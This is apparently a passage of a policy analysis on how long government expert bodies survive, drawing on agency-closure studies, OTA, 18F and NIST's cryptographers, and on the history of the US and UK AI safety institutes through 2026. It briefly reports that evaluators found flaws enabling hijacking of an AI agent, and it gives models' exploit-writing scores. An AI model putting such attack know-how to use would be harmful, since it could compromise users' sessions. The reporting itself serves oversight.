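| Count | Bodies | Ended | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
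| Kaufman | 175 US bodies that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | 142 US agencies, 1933–2011 | 74 (52%) | 1.5% |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal bodies | 63 US bodies from 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |
| British agencies, in Kuipers and colleagues | 153 agencies over 23 years | 109 (71%) | At least 5.4% |

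Kaufman's 0.3% is the wrong rate for an AI institute founded in 2023, because it describes bodies that had already shown they could last, and such an institute has only a short record. At 0.3% a year, a new body would have a 97% chance of lasting ten years. The chance is 68% at Lewis's rate and 58% or less at the British rate.

Even these figures probably understate the risk to a young body, because they spread the risk evenly over its life. At a constant closure rate of 2.5% a year, 78% of the New Deal organisations should have lasted ten years, but only slightly more than half did. The survivors then lasted for decades, and 20 of the 63 lasted at least 50 years, which lowered the average rate.

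### The dangerous years

The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that bureaus become less likely to die as they get older, which implies that the risk is highest in the first year. Carpenter and Lewis argued that the first year should be one of the safest, and they built a mathematical model to explain why.

In this model, a politician sets up an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or stick to its purpose. The politician rarely learns more, and does so only through scandals or visible failures, each of which harms the politician. Closing the agency means severance payments, disruption and usually setting up a replacement, and the original is hard to rebuild. The politician therefore waits until the agency's failures look damaging enough to outweigh both the drawbacks of closing it and the value of learning a little more.

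A new agency has had no time to fail, so its risk of being abolished starts close to zero. The risk rises as the weaker agencies' failures become known, then falls once most of those agencies are gone. Some agencies last indefinitely because they fail too rarely for a politician to abolish them.

To test this, Carpenter and Lewis took 398 agencies from the earlier data, excluding any that were always meant to be temporary. Of these, 227 had ended by 1997, and the median survival time was 12 years. The risk did start low and then rise. They estimated that an agency's odds of ending were about twice as high in its fifth year as in its first. To check whether this pattern simply reflected new governments closing agencies their opponents had created, they accounted for changes of party, and the pattern remained.

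They are less clear about when the danger peaks. Their abstract puts the peak at five years, but their conclusion gives 12 years as the best estimate. In their analysis that assumes least about the shape of the curve, the second and fifth years are about equally risky, and the twelfth and nineteenth look nearly as bad or slightly worse. The data do not support a precise date, but they suggest that the British and American institutes, both about three years old in late 2026, were still entering the dangerous period.

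Political change raises an agency's risk of ending, whatever its age. Lewis found that an agency was 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. When complete control passed from one party to the other, the risk more than tripled.

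This applies to technical bodies too. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which analysed farming for the US government, annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and angered southern conservatives with a survey of a community in Mississippi. After Eisenhower's Republicans took over in 1953, the new agriculture secretary abolished it and split its work between two other agencies.

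Governments also close bodies that their own party founded. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83% of the defunct New Deal organisations ended. Part of the reason is that some of these bodies existed to deal with an emergency. According to Boin and colleagues, the eight relief organisations lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. This is a worrying precedent for the AI institutes, which governments created in a hurry after a surprise. How long the institutes last depends a lot on whether ministers come to see advanced AI as a passing emergency or as a permanent concern, like disease or bad weather.

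Performing well may do little to protect an agency from closure. British executive agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers were more inclined to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. This is some evidence against the theory that politicians close agencies after learning that they have failed, although official targets may not reflect the failures that politicians notice.

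In the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, regulators tended to last longer than other bodies, and advisory organisations tended to end sooner. An institute that tests models and advises ministers but doesn't regulate anyone is more like the advisory organisations than the regulators. The evidence on government debt was mixed. Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when deficits were large, which fits their view that closing an agency costs money up front, but a later study found no effect.

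### Does it help to change mission?

Kaufman thought that bodies survive by adapting. Some researchers who study companies believe the reverse, because change is costly, managers rarely know enough to get it right, and customers and politicians value reliability. Boin and colleagues tested both ideas on the 142 independent agencies. They counted every purpose that an agency added or removed, using the purposes listed in each year's *Government Manual*.

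Forty-two of the agencies never changed their stated mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. On average, changing the mission made no clear difference to an agency's survival.

The timing of a mission change appeared to matter a great deal, however. When an agency changed its mission in the year before Congress passed new legislation affecting it, its risk of ending was about seven times as high. A change two years before the law was associated with a fourfold increase, while a change two years after it was associated with an 88% lower risk. Boin and colleagues concluded that agencies do best to wait for politicians to act and then follow their lead.

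This advice is probably too strong. Each of these timing patterns rests on only 50 or 60 of the 4,885 agency-years in the data. The causation could also be reversed, since an agency already in trouble has good reason to rewrite its mission, and the same trouble may lead Congress to legislate. Changes in an official statement of purpose also may not match changes in the agency's daily work.

With those cautions, the finding fits the American AI institute reasonably well, since the institute changed direction in 2025 on the commerce secretary's orders. But the finding gives no reason to expect a body to keep its original purpose, since one that always follows the government of the day may end up doing something its founders would have opposed.

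### The Office of Technology Assessment

These data include few small expert teams, because Lewis left out research institutions, purely advisory bodies and any office too small to be listed in the *Government Manual*. Four American cases are more like an AI institute, and they can all be compared on legal basis, funding, staff, mission, influence and freedom to publish.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science and technology, had a strong legal basis in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. By the early 1990s OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of just over $20 million a year. It brought in outside specialists for each study and published about 750 reports in all, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. It usually set out several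 policy options and left the choice to Congress.

The influence of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) depended on members of Congress wanting its advice. The Republicans who won the majority in November 1994 had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. Carpenter and Lewis write that the leadership presented closing OTA as a saving, and that many Republicans also resented the office for moving into areas such as health care, which they considered outside its original charter. Some Republicans defended it, and the House voted at one stage to keep a smaller version. But the final bill provided only enough money to shut it down, and OTA closed in September 1995.

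Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or budget. Supporters have tried several times to restart it. A 2019 House spending bill included $6 million to do so, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the money.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later took up some of OTA's work. It began doing technology assessments on a small scale in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, which has since grown to a size comparable to OTA's. OTA's reports remain available and people still cite them, but its staff had scattered long before GAO built its team, so GAO had to recruit and train new people. Congress went without a full replacement for more than 20 years, while the internet, smartphones and social media spread.

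OTA did fairly well by the measure the survival studies use. It lasted 23 years, almost twice the median in Carpenter and Lewis's data, and long enough that its supporters could reasonably have thought it safe.

### 18F and the US Digital Service

The Obama administration created two technology teams in 2014, after the government's health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, failed at its launch the previous autumn. Both recruited engineers and designers from industry, often for fixed terms of a few years. Neither tested AI systems, but both faced the same problem of bringing scarce technical people into government and giving them useful work.

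18F was a consultancy within the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other federal agencies. It had no statute of its own. Agencies hired it to build or rescue software, and their fees were supposed to cover its costs. But in 2016 GSA's inspector general reported that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch.

The team published most of its code, along with guides on how to buy and manage software, so its influence reached well beyond its clients. It helped start Login.gov, which gives people a single account for many federal services. It also survived all of Trump's first term, so a change to a hostile party was not enough by itself to close it.

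In the early hours of 1 March 2025, soon after Trump's second term began, the head of GSA's technology division told 18F's roughly 90 remaining employees that the government had identified their work as non-critical and was eliminating the unit. GSA had created 18F by its own decision, so it could close the unit without a vote in Congress. Login.gov stayed with GSA. Former employees put copies of the guides back online, which preserved much of what they had written down, but agencies could no longer call on the people who had written it.

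The US Digital Service was part of the Executive Office of the President. It sent small teams into departments to fix their most troubled systems, and by the early 2020s it employed around 200 people. Its closeness to the president gave it influence, since a department would find it hard to turn away a team from the White House. It also meant that a new president could overhaul the unit by executive order.

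On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that renamed the U.S. Digital Service the United States DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's drive to cut federal staff and spending. In February the new leadership dismissed about 40 of the existing staff. Later that month another 21 resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise the government's core systems or put sensitive data at risk.

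Judged by its name and budget, the office partly survived. It kept its initials, its funding and its place near the president, and it probably had more power in early 2025 than at any time before. But it had lost its original purpose and many of the people who knew how to pursue it. Lewis would need to examine the case closely to decide whether it counts as an ending.

The two closures happened within weeks of each other, under the same president and as part of the same campaign, so they are better counted as one event than as two independent pieces of evidence.

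### NIST's cryptography group

The fourth team is still at work. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, asked for proposals for an encryption method that federal agencies could use to protect unclassified data. The result was the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, which IBM designed and the National Security Agency (NSA) influenced. The agency now called NIST has employed cryptographers ever since.

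The group has no founding statute. The law assigns its task to NIST, which has been responsible for the security standards of civilian federal computer systems since the Computer Security Act of 1987. The group is funded from NIST's yearly appropriation. Its influence is unusually easy to see, because federal agencies have to follow its standards, and encryption products must pass tests against those standards before companies can sell them to agencies. Banks, software makers and foreign governments mostly follow the standards too.

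During this time the United States removed most of its export controls on strong encryption, which had been among the most important rules on cryptography. It treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. By then anyone could download strong encryption from the internet, so the controls no longer restricted most use of it. Lifting them made the cryptographers' work more valuable, because companies could now sell products with strong encryption around the world and needed a standard to build on.

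This is about the closest historical match for the claim that expertise outlasts rules, but it is imperfect. NIST's cryptographers did not run the export controls, so they lost no duties when the controls ended. A team whose main job is to apply a rule would be in a weaker position if that rule ended.

The group's products went out of date repeatedly. A key in the 1977 standard has 56 binary digits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Searching that many was a formidable task in 1977, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine that found a key in under three days. NIST had already opened a public competition for a replacement. Cryptographers from around the world submitted 15 designs and spent years attacking one another's work. In 2001 NIST adopted the winning design, by two Belgians, as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects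 much of the world's data.

The group also made a very serious mistake in 2006, when it included Dual_EC_DRBG in its published set of approved methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs to make keys. Dual_EC_DRBG relied on two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be added together by a special rule). At each step, the generator holds a secret number s and produces its output from the point sQ and its next secret from the point sP.

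Anyone who knows a number e for which P = eQ can recover sQ from the output and multiply it by e to get sP, the generator's next secret. They can then predict everything that follows. Whoever chose P and Q could have picked them so as to know e, and the points came from the NSA.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007, but NIST left the method in place. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. NIST then told people to stop using the method and dropped it in 2014. An outside panel that reviewed the affair urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice rather than rely on it.

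The group had kept its name, staff, budget and legal basis for seven years while failing on independence, a problem that none of the survival studies would have detected. The panel proposed more technical capacity as the remedy, which is some evidence that weak expertise and weak independence tend to occur together.

The group's latest task has been to replace the public-key methods that secure most internet connections, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them. NIST asked for replacements in 2016, before the existing methods had failed, and accepted 69 candidates for the first round. Outside researchers could again try to break the candidates, and in 2022 they broke two that had reached the later rounds, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers. NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024.

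### One survivor out of four

| | OTA | 18F | US Digital Service | NIST's cryptography group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own statute | A decision by its parent agency | A decision by the president | A statute that gives the task to NIST |
| Money | Yearly appropriation from Congress | Fees from client agencies | White House appropriations | Share of NIST's yearly appropriation |
| Age at closure or takeover | 23 | 11 | 10 | About 50, and still working |
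| Who acted | A new majority in Congress | New leaders at its parent agency | A new president | Nobody |
| The expertise | Scattered, with a new team at GAO from 2019 | Staff dismissed, some products kept | Many staff dismissed or resigned | Renewed several times |

A founding statute does not explain the difference, because Congress stopped funding OTA even though it had the best one. Popularity with users does not explain it by itself either. 18F's clients chose to pay for its help, but they were federal agencies that answered to the same president whose appointees closed 18F.

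A better explanation is that many people outside government depend on the cryptography group. Companies have built its standards into their products and need someone to maintain those standards. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s that agencies survive by attaching themselves to influential outside groups, an idea Carpenter and Lewis trace to Herbert Simon. OTA had no such outside group. Its users were the members of Congress, and an election replaced many of them at once.

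The group also sits several layers down inside a technical agency, far from the president. That may have kept it out of the sort of fight the US Digital Service got caught in, though the survival studies disagree about whether distance from the centre protects a body. Its work is hard for outsiders to follow and has seldom divided the parties. It has also had an obvious next job each time an old standard became outdated. Any one of these, or several together, could explain why the group has lasted.

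Four cases are too few to show why one body survived and the others did not. If only one of the four had a given feature, such as mandatory standards, there would be a one in four chance that this body was also the survivor, even if the feature had no effect. With half a dozen such features to choose from, it is easy to find one that seems to explain the survival.

Luck could also explain the result. At Lewis's average rate of 3.8% a year, an ordinary body has about a 15% chance of lasting 50 years, and the chance that at least one of four would last that long is 47%. The sample is also not random, because people remember OTA and 18F partly for the way they closed. People are much less likely to write the history of a small technical office that did useful work for 40 years without a crisis.

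## What has survived of the US institute since 2023?

Lewis would not count the US institute as ended, because it is still part of NIST and its staff still test AI models. But his definition does not cover much of what has happened to it. By late 2026 the institute had lost three directors, much of its original mission and most of its freedom to publish, while its budget had barely changed.

### The founding under President Biden

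President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London, as the British government opened an international summit on AI safety. Biden's order gave NIST a long list of guidelines and tests to develop, and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, created the institute to do much of this work. The department relied on NIST's general powers, and Congress had not passed a law to create the institute. Because the institute's legal basis did not depend on the executive order, it remained in place when the next president revoked that order.

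The institute gained a leader, a budget and access to models in 2024. In February the department appointed Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in the Biden White House, as the first director. More than 200 companies, universities and other groups joined a consortium to help with standards. In March, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute that fiscal year. In April, Paul Christiano, who had led early work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, became its head of AI safety.

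In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to share models with the institute before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings within weeks of each release. For example, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. These reports gave the public a government assessment of leading American models, something that later became much harder to find.

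In November 2024 the institute also set up a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and other agencies to test models for threats to national security. The turn towards security therefore began under President Biden, though people associate it with President Trump.

### The first months of 2025

In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed a new one directing agencies to review everything they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had created it, but its future now depended on the department's new leaders.

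Kelly left in early February. A few days later, Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris without anyone from the institute. Later that month, news reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Probationary employees are in their first year or two in a post and have much less legal protection against dismissal than longer-serving colleagues. Because the institute was barely a year old, nearly everyone there was on probation, and a cut on that scale could have emptied it.

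The institute escaped that fate, but its purpose had begun to change about three months before its name did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the consortium a new agreement that left out references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. It asked them instead to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The founding director had left and the institute had lost influence, but its budget, legal basis and agreements with the two developers did not change.

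### The old and new missions

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI. He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised the renamed centre would not hold innovators back.

The department published a list of six tasks when it announced the new name. NIST's page for the centre still lists them in almost the same words, except that "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI". The table compares the tasks with the White House's November 2023 description of the institute.

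| Subject | November 2023 | Since June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Guidelines, tools and benchmarks for reducing the risks of AI | Guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving security | Kept, but narrower |
| Testing | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including simulated attacks | Unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept, but narrower |
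| Companies | Partnership with industry | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and a role as industry's main contact in government | Kept and strengthened |
| Regulators | Technical guidance on discrimination, privacy, transparency and the labelling of AI-generated content | Nothing | Dropped |
| Outside experts | Partnership with universities and civil society | Nothing beyond industry and evaluators | Mostly dropped |
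| Allies | Shared information and research with similar institutes abroad | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and American dominance of international standards | Replaced |
| Foreign AI | Nothing | Assessments of rivals' abilities, of how widely people use foreign systems, and of hidden flaws and foreign influence | Added |
| Other agencies | Nothing specific | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Added to the text, though the work had begun in 2024 |

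The new list does not include the word "safety". Most of the surviving tasks need engineers, such as running tests and writing technical guidelines, while most of the dropped work concerned individual rights. This helps explain how the centre could change its political priorities without replacing all its technical staff. A tester who can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack is useful both to an administration worried about safety and to one worried about China.

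The testing task refers to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This wording gives the staff less reason to study dangers that nobody can yet show in a test, such as a future system that escapes human control. The task also has the centre lead only "unclassified" evaluations, which left room for another agency to lead classified ones. Trump gave that job to three other agencies a year later.

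### More tasks for the same money

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, gave CAISI far more to do. The centre was to:

- test leading American models for risks to national security, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that know about cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats
- look for backdoors and other hidden flaws in rivals' systems, and track how widely people use those systems
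- test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- help other federal agencies evaluate the AI they buy, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods
- join a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding how models work internally
- help prepare the government's response to AI incidents, and help the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing warnings about AI threats.

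The plan also made it a priority for several agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers, but it provided no money to pay them. The Institute for Progress estimated that all this work would cost $84 million a year, more than eight times what the centre had.

CAISI still accomplished a good deal that year. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the centre's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is one of the clearest public cases of the centre's work changing what a developer did.

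The same month, CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. In November, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated that model the most capable from China at the time of its release.

By the end of 2025, the centre had a new name and a new mission, and it had lost its first director. It still had access to models, its staff could publish, and at least one developer had acted on their findings. People who believe that expertise outlasts rules could reasonably have called the centre a success.

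### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and removed him within days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, said Burns was removed four days into his tenure, while other reports said it happened before he had formally taken up the post. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) states that the administration hired the director and then fired him within days, which is consistent with either account.

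Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The administration had certainly shown hostility earlier in the year, when it declared the company a risk to the government's supply chain after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But this explanation comes from the president's opponents, and Khanna was still asking the Commerce Department for its reasons in August.

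Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. The same official said that Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates for the job, which gives the official's version some support. Even so, Fall left after three months with no successor ready, which hardly suggests a well-planned handover.

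Raman, an engineer who had taken charge of NIST on 30 June, also became acting director of the centre. The department told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. ABC News reported that the post was still vacant in early November.

The list of directors may not show who ran the centre in these months. Reuters, citing a Commerce official, reported that around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If this is right, the White House gained a direct say in the centre at around the time it was changing directors, well before the change became public in the autumn.

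### The June order and the halt on publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

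The most sensitive testing went to other agencies. Trump told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, pointed out in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios that these agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

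CAISI had been doing this kind of work for two years. People who spoke to the Journal said some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI already did. The order did not formally contradict CAISI's mission, which covered only unclassified evaluations. But if the results that matter most to ministers come from a classified process, CAISI has less influence, even though its own tests may continue.

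A week later, on 9 June, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The centre would continue testing and sharing its results inside government. The officials worried that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

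### What the halt covered

ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the centre's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after news of the halt, so the report could not already have been in print when the halt began. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month.

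Later events suggest that the administration did not lift the halt before July, although the halt was described as a pause. Khanna was still asking in August why officials had blocked the centre's reports. By then the White House had completed its voluntary testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so one obvious reason for the pause had weakened. Three months later ABC News still described publication as stopped.

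A better explanation is that the halt applied to reports on leading American models. Hsiao said it concerned the capabilities of "leading AI models", and neither Chinese model was at the frontier. Exempting Chinese models would also make political sense, because a report that a Chinese model trails its American rivals supports the administration's message, while a report on how well an American model can hack might alarm the public or embarrass its developer. This is an inference, since the wording of the instruction is not public. Officials may also have approved each report separately.

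Officials probably did not want to keep every finding about dangerous abilities secret, because CAISI published some in its GLM-5.2 report. It wrote that the model refused most plainly malicious requests but never refused to help in ten tests of writing working exploits. CAISI also included scores for three leading American models as comparisons, so readers could still learn something about those models, but only from a report on a Chinese one. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

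For the same report, CAISI tested the abilities of the three American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so the staff must have had special access. At least until July, then, the halt on publishing had not ended the centre's working relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

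Some findings about Chinese models also stopped appearing. The DeepSeek report of September 2025 covered censorship and propaganda. The GLM-5.2 report covers ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. Khanna asked Lutnick why, and whether the centre would test future Chinese models for it. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to run such tests and publish the results "as appropriate", so officials could withhold them without breaking the plan's terms. It is unknown whether the staff still run the tests.

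Despite the halt, the centre could also still publish guidance on how to test models, even if it could not publish what its tests of the leading ones had found. On 24 November 2026, two weeks after the ABC News story, NIST opened a draft from the centre for public comment until 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "Uplift" means how much better people perform a task with an AI system's help than without it.

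ABC News was therefore right about the main point, but its summary was too broad. The public stopped getting the centre's reports on leading American models in June, but two reports on Chinese models came out in July, and the centre's page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment in its news section in late November. ABC News also dates questions from Congress to August, but Budd had already written in June asking that the centre be free to publish its research where possible.

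### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". By 30 September NIST had renamed its main topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*, although the description of the picture at the top still referred to "areas of AI". By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

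This second renaming changed much less than the first. Lutnick's 2025 renaming came with a new mission, but this time the six tasks stayed the same apart from the new term. The more serious events of 2026 were the loss of the centre's directors and the halt on its reports.

More important changes followed within weeks. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. Under that month's plan, three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

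ABC News reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The story does not establish whether this was a looser form of the October plan or a separate arrangement. Either way, the centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department while its staff answered, at least in part, to people outside the department. Critics feared that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expected the centre to gain attention and perhaps money.

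The centre's place in the testing framework is also hard to judge from outside. Reuters described it as having a role in testing models before deployment, but the White House had not published the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and had reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to Khanna, the centre had also removed documents about its agreements with developers from public view.

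The centre may still have gained access to more companies' models. In May 2026, before the halt, DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the US government early access to unreleased models. That would add three large developers to the two from 2024. Because the framework and the agreements are not public, outsiders cannot tell which models each company shares, how early it shares them, or whether the centre's staff or the NSA's see them first.

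### Money and staff

The budget is the steadiest of the nine measures. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024 and, in January 2026, allowed the same for fiscal 2026. It set no minimum, so NIST could legally spend less. The $10 million is about one-eighth of what the institute's British counterpart receives, according to ABC News.

Even if NIST spends the full amount, level funding is a cut in practice, because prices and AI engineers' pay have risen since 2024 and the Action Plan added many duties. The centre also has to test more models, from more developers, on harder tasks that use more computing power.

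Headcount is much harder to track because there does not seem to be a reliable public series. The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people if the centre spent it on nothing else. The actual number could be higher if other parts of NIST lend staff or computing power, or lower because the budget must also cover administration.

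Even small losses matter to a team of 28. If the White House took three senior officials, the team would lose more than a tenth of its staff, and probably the people who knew most about the agreements with developers. ABC News also reported that the centre had "experienced departures", but did not say how many people had left or who they were.

### The nine measures over three years

The institute did not become a different body on any single date. The change of mission in 2025 left its capacity to test and publish largely intact. The events of 2026 did more damage to its leadership and independence, although its written tasks hardly changed. The table shows its position at the end of each year, except for 2026, which is based on the latest public information from November. The only new development concerning its legal basis is the bill to establish the centre in law, which a House committee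 advanced in June. Roll Call credits the bill to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

| Measure | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Legal basis | Decision by the Commerce Department | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a bill before Congress |
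| Budget | Up to $10 million a year | Little changed, with up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 agreed in January | $10 million a year |
| Headcount | Small, with no reliable public figure | No reliable public figure, after the threat of mass dismissals | No reliable public figure, after further departures |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director | Kelly gone since February | NIST's director, as acting head |
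| Mission | Safety, including individual rights and national security | National security, competition and foreign AI | Unchanged apart from "SI" for "AI" |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary access continued | Special access in July, with current terms not public |
| Freedom to publish | Joint reports on leading American models | Reports on Chinese models, including censorship | No public reports on leading American models since June, but guidance on methods continues |
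| Influence on decisions | Test results shared with two developers | OpenAI fixed flaws that the staff had found | A role in testing before release, but other agencies run the classified cyber tests |

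## What has survived of the UK institute since 2023?

The UK institute has outlasted the department that created it. Since 2023 it has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, had four names (counting those of the taskforce it grew out of) and lost two directors. Its American counterpart has had about as much upheaval. Yet in 2026 the UK institute had roughly three times as many technical staff as in 2024, had been promised much more money, and was still publishing its findings on leading models.

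The institute's survival after three years would prove little on its own, and the other measures are more informative. If British agencies end at a steady rate of 5.4% a year, as the British count in Kuipers and colleagues' review implies, about 85% of them last three years.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the team that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines and wanted it to help the country build and adopt models like the one behind ChatGPT. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) instead traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even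 them. That meeting took place in May, after the taskforce was announced, so it probably matters more as a reason why the taskforce's purpose soon changed.

In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had publicly warned about the race to build very powerful AI. He found that the department employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI, and he hired more from companies and universities. The taskforce's main purpose became studying the dangers of advanced models. The Foundation Model Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak launched it at the Bletchley Park summit. All these changes took place within seven months and under one prime minister.

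DSIT chose four subjects for the institute's early tests: uses of AI that could help criminals or weapon-makers, harms to society such as discrimination and damage to democracy, the strength of safeguards, and the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The department also wrote that both safety and security were in scope, 15 months before "security" replaced "safety" in the institute's name.

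Sunak's government promised to keep funding the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. No law bound later ministers to keep that promise.

### A new party in government

Labour kept the institute after winning the general election of July 2024, when the institute was eight months old. Agencies in both the United States and Britain have been more likely to close under leaders who did not create them, and the new government was also looking for savings. In August it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

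Labour had its own reason to want the institute. Its manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and a government that planned such rules would need people who understood the models. Two years later, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie recalled the promise and was still urging ministers to introduce the rules. The team therefore outlasted a plan for rules, which is weaker evidence that expertise lasts than if it had outlasted rules already in force.

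The people who ran the research stayed too. Hogarth, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield all joined before the election and were still there in mid-2026.

Access to models improved during the same year. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic did so in June, and by December the British and American institutes had published their joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers had agreed at Bletchley to cooperate on testing, but the institute took about a year to make that testing regular.

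### What the renaming changed

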